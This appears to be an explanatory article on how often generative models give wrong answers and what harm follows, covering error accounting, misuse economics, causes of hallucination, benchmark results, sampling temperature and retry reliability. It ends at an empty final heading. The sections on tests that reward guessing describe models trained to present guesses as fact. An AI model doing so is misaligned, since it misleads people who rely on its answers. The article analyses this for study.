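# Harm from inaccurate generative models when their outputs go unchecked

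## What it means for a wrong output to go unchecked

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text, code, images or other data. The best known are large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and write a reply one small piece at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely pieces. The same question can therefore get different answers, and some of those answers are wrong.

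A wrong answer does little damage until a person, or a program acting for them, acts on it. Whether a model that is usually right can still cause serious harm therefore depends a good deal on what happens before then, especially whether anybody checks the answer. A model's errors also affect people who want to use it to hurt others, but in quite a different way.

### Errors and checks

A hallucination is a false or made-up statement that a model presents as fact. ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, gives the example of a model recommending insulin for severe hypoglycemia. This advice could kill, because the patient's blood sugar is already too low and insulin lowers it further. Other wrong outputs include flawed computer code, misleading advice and failures of basic reasoning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

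The error rate is the share of a model's outputs that are wrong on a stated kind of task. A model's error rate varies by task, so no single number describes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. It also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, a figure that applies only to the questions and models in that study. Hallucinations and many other failures became less likely during 2025, but mistakes on complex tasks remained common, and the report's experts found no combination of methods that makes models reliable enough for critical uses.

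Verification means finding out whether an output is right before relying on it. A person, a software test, a second model or a laboratory experiment may do the checking. Each check takes some amount of time, money and skill, and sometimes involves risk, but the amounts vary widely. A person can see in a second whether a picture shows a dog. A pharmacist needs a few minutes and a reference work to confirm a dose, and confirming a prediction about how living cells will behave may take weeks of laboratory work.

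Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory of this cost. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power grows, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on limited human time and experience. In their account, the first popular uses of generative models (chat, images, short bursts of code) were mostly ones where people can verify an output in seconds. They argue this from theory and do not measure it. The argument fits images better than chat, since someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine usually doesn't know the answer.

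An undetected error is a wrong output that somebody relies on because nobody noticed it was wrong. This can happen because nobody checked the output or because a verifier accepted it as right, which is called a false positive. A wrong insulin dose, for example, is equally dangerous to the patient in both cases.

People have less opportunity to check the outputs of an agent, which is a model that takes actions itself, for example by running software or using websites. The output can itself be the action, so a person may have no chance to step in before it takes effect.

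### Two routes to harm

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) is an early and influential paper, written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. It sorts 21 risks into six areas, two of which correspond to the two ways an unreliable model can lead to serious harm.

One category is "misinformation harms", in which someone relies on a poor output in good faith and is harmed, though nobody intended it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this harm can be material, as when a wrong dosage injures a patient, bad legal advice leads someone to break the law unknowingly, or a driver in a foreign country follows the wrong traffic rule and causes a crash. They add that leaving out critical information can mislead as badly as stating something false. In one of their invented exchanges, a user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea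 and double vision, and the model replies that this is probably a hangover. These symptoms can be signs of an aneurysm, which needs emergency care.

The other area is "malicious uses", or misuse, in which someone deliberately uses the model to harm others. Weidinger and colleagues list disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks and illegitimate surveillance.

The paper's evidence is now dated. To show that bad information causes material harm, the paper relies largely on plausible scenarios, along with a test in which medical practitioners got a chatbot to encourage a fictitious patient's suicide. It classes the malicious uses as anticipated but not yet observed. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could cite real misdiagnoses, faulty legal briefs and financial losses from bad information, and scams, fraud and cyberattacks from deliberate misuse. It also treats the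 two as separate categories, called "malfunctions" and "malicious use".

### Counting undetected errors

For good-faith reliance, some simple accounting goes a long way:

expected harm = N × e × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of times people use the model for some task, and e is the error rate on that task. d is the share of errors that somebody catches in time, so 1 − d is the share that goes undetected. L is the average loss per undetected error.

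Suppose people use a model a million times and 2% of its outputs are wrong. If checking catches 90% of those 20,000 wrong outputs, 2,000 go undetected. At an average loss of $50 each, the expected harm is $100,000. A 2% error rate and a 90% catch rate both sound good, but they still leave 2,000 undetected errors because the model is used so many times.

The result depends heavily on L, the average loss per undetected error, which is the hardest of the four quantities to know. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models over long periods, participants saw harmful outputs as different in kind from failed ones, because a failed output means extra work while acting on a harmful one does damage that asking again cannot undo. One participant had been told to sterilise laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. An average can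 also hide how the harm is distributed. Suppose that 1,990 of the 2,000 undetected errors cost $10 each and the other ten cost $1 million each. The average loss is then about $5,000, although no single error costs close to that, and practically all of the harm comes from ten outputs in a million.

The share of wrong outputs caught, d, is the share that anyone checks multiplied by the share of those checks that find the error. Someone who checks everything and misses one error in ten catches 90%. Someone equally careful who checks only half of the outputs catches 45%, which raises the undetected errors in the example above from 2,000 to 11,000. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 38% of participants said they always verify a model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. These are percentages of people describing their own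 habits, so they don't give a value for d, but they suggest that a 90% catch rate is optimistic for ordinary use.

A check that costs c is worth doing when c is less than e × d × L, the loss it prevents on average. With the numbers above, that limit is 90 cents, which buys about a minute of somebody's time at $54 an hour. If an undetected error costs $5,000, the limit rises to $90. This assumes that whoever pays for the check also bears the loss. When somebody else bears the loss, skipping the check can be cheaper for the person deciding but worse for everyone together, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy unverified output for this reason.

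The four quantities also influence one another, so a lower error rate does not guarantee less harm. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will come to rely heavily on the better model. Over 1,000 uses, the better model makes 10 errors and the worse one 500. Even if nobody checks the better model, users of the worse one must catch more than 98% of its errors to leave fewer than 10 undetected. They are unlikely to catch that many, so with equal use and equal stakes the better model would probably do less harm. In practice, few people would ask a model about their medication if it were wrong half the time, while the better model might get a hundred times the use, on more serious matters. The suggestion is plausible mainly because reliability increases N and L, though laxer checking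 also contributes.

### Why misuse needs a different account

The formula assumes that a wrong output hurts whoever relies on it and that everyone involved wants it caught. Neither assumption holds for misuse. In a fraud, the victim is harmed by the attempts that succeed, while failed attempts are a problem only for the fraudster.

A model that fails 98% of the time would be useless to an honest user, but a misuser who makes a million attempts with it still gets 20,000 successes, and the victims' losses depend on those. A higher error rate therefore reduces the harm to victims of misuse, whereas it increases the harm when people rely on outputs in good faith. An easy, accurate check protects honest users from bad outputs, but it also lets misusers discard the failures and keep what works.

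What limits the misuser is the price of failing. Let G be the gain from a successful attempt, F the cost of a failed one, and c the cost of making and checking any attempt. The misuser comes out ahead on average when

(1 − e) × G > e × F + c

At a failure rate of 98%, and with c close to zero, a success has to be worth more than 49 times what a failure costs. That is easy to satisfy if a failure means an ignored message. If it means months of lost work or an arrest, it may be impossible. The victims' losses appear nowhere in the inequality, so a misuser can cause a great deal of harm for a small gain. (Some misusers want the harm itself and not money. For them G stands for whatever they value, and the comparison is much less tidy.)

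*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) makes a version of this argument for computer security. It argues that attackers can rerun or adjust a failed attempt with minimal consequences, while defenders suffer both from false alarms, which disrupt normal work, and from the threats they miss. F is therefore small for the attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) agrees that attackers tolerate failure better, but adds that a failed attempt can reveal the attacker's intent, techniques or infrastructure and make the next attempt harder. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) disputes that the advantage must go to the attacker and calls for experiments that put both sides under realistic constraints, instead of more risk modelling. That seems fair, since the inequality only identifies which quantities matter and someone still has to measure them. A value of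 F for computer intrusion also tells us little about F in a laboratory.

"Wrong" means different things in the two routes. Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* warned that fluent but unreliable chatbots "could create an avalanche of misinformation". A fluent falsehood is an error to a student looking for facts, but it may be exactly what a propagandist wants. In misuse, e therefore has to stand for the share of outputs that fail the misuser's purpose, which can be far lower than the share that are untrue.

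### Two opposing intuitions

If Anyone Builds It's *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of the online companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues against the view that generative models are too unreliable to be dangerous. It acknowledges that the models of mid-2025 made things up too often to build a moon rocket, which requires long chains of reasoning with very few errors. But it argues that this is not reassuring, because reliability might hold AI back for years or might turn out to be the last missing piece.

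TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* reports that the international experts judged in February 2026 that AI systems working alone could mount only limited cyberattacks, because they could not reliably complete every stage of a long operation. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. This describes systems from before December 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the length of task agents can handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The finding also covered only attacks without human involvement. The experts found that AI could assist at many stages of an attack, and a human attacker who catches the model's mistakes provides the checking that the agent lacked.

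Others hold that the models are dangerous because they are unreliable. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls generative AI "inherently unreliable" and wants it barred from controlling any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a narrower position in February 2026, writing that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though it allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

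The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about misuse and the second mostly about reliance, and both could be true of the same model. The first doesn't hold when a misuser can tolerate many failed attempts or easily tell which attempts succeeded. The second is much weaker when somebody catches nearly all the errors before they do damage, or when the errors that get through do little harm.

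## Why models give wrong answers and what temperature changes

A model can give a wrong answer because its training never supplied the right one, or supplied a false one. It can also present a guess as fact, because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing over saying "I don't know". A model will also sometimes get a question wrong that it usually gets right, because the software picks each piece of text partly at random. Lowering the temperature only makes this picking less random, so whether it helps depends on whether the model is already more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one.

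### What training leaves out

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn this model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic tests rate highly.

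In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would produce errors even if every training document were true. In one example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Models misspell words much less often than they get birthdays wrong, because spelling follows patterns that appear in nearly every document. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from a pattern or from other facts, so unless the date appears in the training data often enough for the model to learn it, the model can only produce a plausible date.

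Kalai and colleagues quantify this with an old statistical result of Alan Turing's, which says that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there only once, many other birthdays probably never appear at all, and a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model is more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only in one obituary than if, like Einstein's, it appears on thousands of pages.

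The proof turns text generation into a sorting task. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half random errors, and a classifier that has to tell which are which. Any language model can do this job if we call a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely generated errors would give them very little probability, so it would also sort the pile well. Where sorting is hopeless, then, generation has to go wrong too. The exact relationship is

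error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − two correction terms

If the facts are so arbitrary that sorting the statements is no better than tossing a coin, half the statements are sorted wrongly and the bound approaches 100%.

The first correction term is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. A model is calibrated when the two match, so about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability are true. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, which keeps the second term small.

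That second term also shows how a model could avoid hallucinating. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it imitates human text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that only base models have to hallucinate, contrary to the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. The same four researchers restated the result in *Nature* the following spring, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that errors are unavoidable for one-off details but not for recurring regularities such as grammar.

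Besides getting rare facts wrong, a model can fail because it is badly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", even though the word was spelled out in the question. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and the model receives this name as something like D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

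Training data contain many mistakes, conspiracy theories and outdated claims, and models repeat some of them. Post-training removes many common misconceptions. Other errors come from questions unlike anything in the training data, or from problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think post-training often teaches models to guess when they don't know the answer, though it could in principle teach them to admit ignorance. They attribute this to how the field scores models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to their paper, compares the situation to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might be right but a blank is certain to score zero. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with only a 10% chance of being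 right still earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance always earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it would give a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score from answering is

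p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With t at 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and the model should keep quiet unless it is at least 90% sure.

Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does in practice (L in the harm formula). Kalai and colleagues call this impractical because the harm varies by application and user. A threshold of 0.1 is acceptable to someone naming a pub quiz team, but a person dosing insulin would want one well above 0.9. Stating the threshold openly lets the same model serve both users.

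The exam argument shows which behaviour earns the best score. It is harder to determine empirically how much of the hallucination in current models comes from pursuing such scores. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations set incentives for the people who train the models.

### How often current models are wrong

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) presents a deliberately difficult test with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

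An automatic judge then picks out individual claims, looks for the cited source and reads its full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model attributed to it. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge marks the whole answer as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The table gives results for five of the 17 configurations, as percentages of claims or, for programming, of answers.

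| Model, in Fan and colleagues' test | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |

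These rates probably overstate how often the models said something false. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and so does a claim that the source supports only in part. In one of the paper's examples, a model cited a real paper about a set of test questions but added that the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when that paper requires answers that don't change over time. The judge can also be wrong. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students had checked by hand, it agreed with them 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

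Web search mostly fixed the problem of invented sources. For Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims whose content the source didn't support also fell, from 83.9%, but was still 29.5%. Readers who check only that a cited paper exists will therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

Larger and newer models did better, and reasoning usually helped, but more reasoning didn't always help further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its claims without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Fan and colleagues point out that stronger reasoning produces longer, more detailed answers, and any of the added details could be wrong.

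A separate experiment in the same paper fits the idea that models guess when a guess might succeed. Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but were much more likely to make something up about the obscure ones. The suggested reason is that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess look worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none.

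A per-claim accuracy rate can also make a whole document seem more reliable than it is. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study of language models in industrial engineering, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) note that if each of n items is right with probability p, all of them are right with probability pⁿ. A document with ten items, each 90% likely to be right, therefore has only a 35% chance of containing no errors. They offer this formula only as an aid to intuition, because errors cluster. One misread requirement can make everything after it wrong, and one sound step can keep many later items right.

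The models in the HalluHard table are now about a year old or more, and newer ones have improved a great deal on at least one test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals don't change it. This amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind it, reported in the first results that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

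A revised version, released in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, and the difference implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or partly answers the remaining 9% or so. The revision lowered most models' scores, so if anything the comparison with 2025 understates the progress.

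Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or a refusal, on the questions it failed to get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is a little over half (12 of 21). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, which means they nearly always hold back when they don't have the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8%. A model can do well on this measure while answering very few questions.

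For anyone who relies on a model without checking, the 12% matters more than the "little over half" because it is the model's error rate on these questions. Neither figure applies to HalluHard's long, cited answers.

### From scores to text

Sampling adds errors beyond those that come from what a model has learned. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, describe where the sampling probabilities come from. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

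Temperature enters through the softmax. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between scores matter. Dividing by a T below 1 widens the gaps, so the leading token takes a bigger share. Dividing by a T above 1 narrows them, which spreads the probability more evenly. At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, because it would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score every time. This is greedy decoding.

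Greedy decoding hides from the user how close the probabilities of the possible answers were. Sun and Zhang give the example of a model choosing between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, after Pampers cuts its price. The greedy answer flips if the probability of Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but stays the same if it rises from 0.01 to 0.49, a far bigger change.

Developers often combine temperature with a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then scale up the remaining tokens' probabilities so that they add up to one.

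If a model gives five tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.80. The nucleus shrinks to one token when the model strongly favours a single continuation and grows when many are plausible. Both methods guard against very unlikely tokens, but neither tests whether a continuation is true. If the right answer is the fourth token, both methods remove it, so the model can't give it.

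An early error can affect the rest of a model's output, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. In HalluHard's research questions, between about 4% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers. Hallucinations also became more common as conversations went on, except in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to narrow the task.

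### The favourite answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each a single token. The right one has a probability of 0.70 and the wrong one 0.30, so the odds of the right answer are 7 to 3. Applying a temperature T in the softmax raises those odds to the power 1/T. Setting T = 0.5 squares them to 49 to 9, which gives the right answer a probability of about 0.84. Setting T = 2 takes their square root, about 1.53 to 1, which gives it a probability of about 0.60.

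Now swap the two, so that the model favours the wrong answer. The same arithmetic works against the truth.

| Temperature | Right answer is the favourite | Right answer is the underdog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If 1,000 people ask each question at temperature 1, about 300 get a wrong answer to the first and 700 to the second. At 0.5, the figures are about 155 and 845. At zero, all 1,000 get a wrong answer to the second question and none to the first. The total is 1,000 wrong answers in each case, so lowering the temperature only moves errors from the first question to the second.

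Lowering the temperature reduces the total number of wrong answers only if the model favours right answers more often than wrong ones, as a decent model normally does. For example, if a calibrated model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.70 on many two-answer questions, that answer is right 70% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 then gets 58% of the questions right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), temperature 0.5 gets about 64%, and greedy decoding gets 70%. Low temperature should therefore improve average accuracy when the model is unsure but usually favours the right answer.

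Lowering the temperature helps little in two common situations. The first is when the model is already nearly certain. A top choice with probability 0.99 rises to about 0.9999 at temperature 0.5, and hardly anybody would notice the difference. The second is when the model doesn't know the answer. If it gives all 365 days the same score for somebody's birthday, dividing those scores by any temperature leaves them equal, and the chance of naming the right day stays at 1 in 365. Greedy decoding will pick one day because of some trivial difference in the scores and then repeat it to everyone who asks.

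Freeman and colleagues make the same distinction without the arithmetic. In their view, lowering the temperature can reduce variation between runs but can't prevent hallucinations that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model. For that reason, they don't count lowering the temperature among their methods against hallucination.

Consistency is also a drawback when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Someone who asks twice and gets two different answers has a reason to check. At temperature zero, the model repeats the same false answer word for word, or nearly so, and the user can easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

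### What happens when researchers change the setting

Fan and colleagues reran all of HalluHard at different temperatures with two models. GLM-4.7, an open Chinese reasoning model, hallucinated 77.1% on average at temperature 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at 1. Rates within single domains varied more. GLM's rate on legal cases fell from 67.7% to 64.6% and then rose to 69.4%, but this looks like noise, and the rates in different domains didn't change together.

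This is roughly what the worked example predicts for a test full of obscure facts, where errors come from missing knowledge. Temperature could still affect accuracy in other cases. HalluHard tested no temperatures above 1, and greedy decoding has more room to help on a test where the model usually gives the right answer the highest probability.

In 2025, Omar and colleagues tried to provoke hallucinations from several models during clinical decision support. They found that a temperature of zero did not significantly reduce the hallucinations, according to Fan and colleagues. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to introducing language models in healthcare, cites evidence that changing the temperature had no significant effect on how consistently various models performed across clinical tasks. The guide adds that adjusting the setting may become obsolete.

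A small experiment on rewriting documents even seems to show errors falling as the temperature rises. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 made-up résumés to suit job advertisements, which they designed to tempt it into false claims. Software counted certain errors, such as a technology that didn't exist when the person held the job, or a cloud service from a company the original never mentioned. When the model ran without safeguards, the software found 2.48 errors per résumé at temperature 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1.

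Indukuri and Agrawal rightly warn against reading much into the drop in errors at higher temperatures. The errors were very unevenly spread, with an average of 2.48 per résumé at temperature 0 and a standard deviation of 3.84. The 95% confidence interval around that average is plus or minus 1.50, while the drop from temperature 0 to temperature 1 is 0.68. If the trend is real, it may be because the most likely way to rewrite a résumé is to copy keywords from the advertisement, which produces errors, and a higher temperature makes an accurate version more likely.

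When Indukuri and Agrawal switched on all their safeguards, including explicit instructions not to invent anything, the trend reversed, and errors rose from 0.12 per résumé at temperature 0 to 0.24 at temperature 1. At temperature 1, but not at 0, the model gave a bank analyst who had left the job in 2019 experience with "vector databases for semantic search", which they date to 2022. They interpret this as a sign that models follow instructions less faithfully when sampling is more random. This makes sense, because once an instruction has made the truthful version the most likely, a higher temperature can only make it less likely. But the counts are tiny, rising from three errors to six across all 25 résumés.

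Lowering the temperature alone did not clearly reduce hallucinations in any of these experiments. They covered few models and used tests designed to provoke errors, so a lower temperature could still help modestly on easier everyday questions.

### What a higher temperature is good for

Many tasks have no single right answer. Somebody who wants ten names for a café, or several openings for a story, gets little from a model that gives the same one each time. Variety can also help doctors who want a list of possible diagnoses. According to *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, a low temperature may favour the most probable diagnoses and overlook a rare one, while a high temperature brings in less likely possibilities along with more implausible or inappropriate ones. Like the underdog in the worked example, a rare diagnosis has a better chance of appearing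 at a higher temperature, but this only helps if a doctor can tell it from the bad suggestions that appear with it.

At temperatures far enough above 1, text becomes incoherent because the vocabulary is so large, a factor the two-answer example leaves out. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.001 equally. At temperature 1, the software picks a senseless token once in a thousand steps. At 1.5, it does so about a third of the time. At 2, it does so in ten steps out of eleven, because the software takes the square root of each probability before rescaling them all to sum to 1. The square root multiplies each senseless token's probability by 10,000 and barely changes the sensible token's. Real probabilities are less evenly spread, and there are usually several sensible tokens, but the mechanism is the same. Each senseless token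 also becomes part of the text that the model has to continue, which makes the next step harder to get right.

A cut-off such as nucleus sampling can prevent this if the software applies it before the temperature. In the example, a nucleus of 0.95 would keep only the sensible token. If the software applies the temperature first, that token has about 9% of the probability at T = 2, and the same cut-off keeps nearly all of the nonsense tokens. Two systems with identical settings can therefore behave quite differently.

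A very low temperature can also trap a model in a loop of repeated text. When the most likely continuation of a passage is to repeat it, greedy decoding repeats it, which makes another repetition even more likely. Greedy decoding cannot break the loop because that would require choosing a less likely token.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often produces different text for the same question, even though it involves no random choice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding.

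Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A language model's scores are computed from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order shifts the scores slightly.

Thinking Machines says the usual explanation is wrong for the calculations that normally produce a model's answers. That explanation was that chips do many calculations in parallel and add the results in whatever order they finish. A server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same results.

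To save time, a server handles questions from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with the number of requests, and it affects how the software splits up the sums and therefore how they are rounded. So a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, although no information leaks from one user to another. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then differ.

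Thinking Machines tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City". Both are correct because Queens is part of the city, so variation alone doesn't mean that an answer is wrong.

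The company then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Repeatable outputs help anyone trying to reproduce a failure or audit a decision, but the fix doesn't make the outputs more accurate. If a model's most likely answer is false, it will now give that answer every time.

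Rounding can still affect whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size, the number of chips and the chip version can significantly change a model's responses under greedy decoding. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because they write long chains of intermediate steps, and a small rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different final answer.

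OpenAI no longer lets users change the temperature on some models, so Fan and colleagues ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at the default setting. Google still let users adjust the temperature on Gemini 3 but strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0. It warned that lower settings "may lead to unexpected behavior, such as looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Somebody who lowers Gemini 3's temperature to get more accurate answers may therefore get less accurate ones.

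## What repetition and checking do to an unreliable model

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on how often somebody uses it and whether a single success is enough. Somebody who needs one success can often get it by trying repeatedly, even if the model is right only 2% of the time. But a model that is right 98% of the time usually won't produce fifty successes in a row.

### One success or all of them

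Let p be the chance that one output is right, which is one minus the error rate. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 2%, this comes to 18% after 10 tries and 87% after 100.

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k tries succeed is pᵏ. Freeman and colleagues applied this formula to the items in a document, and it also fits a chain of steps in which any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets 98% of steps right has an 82% chance of completing 10 steps and a 36% chance of completing 50. To complete 50 steps nine times out of ten, it would have to get 99.8% of them right.

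The same success rate can make success or failure nearly certain, depending on whether a task needs one correct output or needs every output to be correct. A model that is right half the time has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries and a 0.1% chance of being right all ten times.

Researchers evaluate repeated attempts with two measures, pass@k and pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that pass@k measures whether a model can complete a task when allowed retries, and pass^k measures whether it can do so consistently.

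Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Each agent talked to a simulated customer or employee and used software tools. Automatic checks then examined the resulting records, so an agent that changed the wrong record failed even if its reply sounded fine. Each model tried every task 20 times.

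Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded on 51.7% of its tries. Over 20 tries at each task, it succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks but every time on only 10.9%. Claude Opus 5 had the best single-try score, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks every time. Kimi-K3, a large open model, scored 57.4% on a single try and completed 17.6% of the tasks every time. Claude's lead over Kimi-K3 was 9 points on a single try and 30 points on all 20. That difference matters a great deal to a company planning to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised.

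### When the formulas mislead

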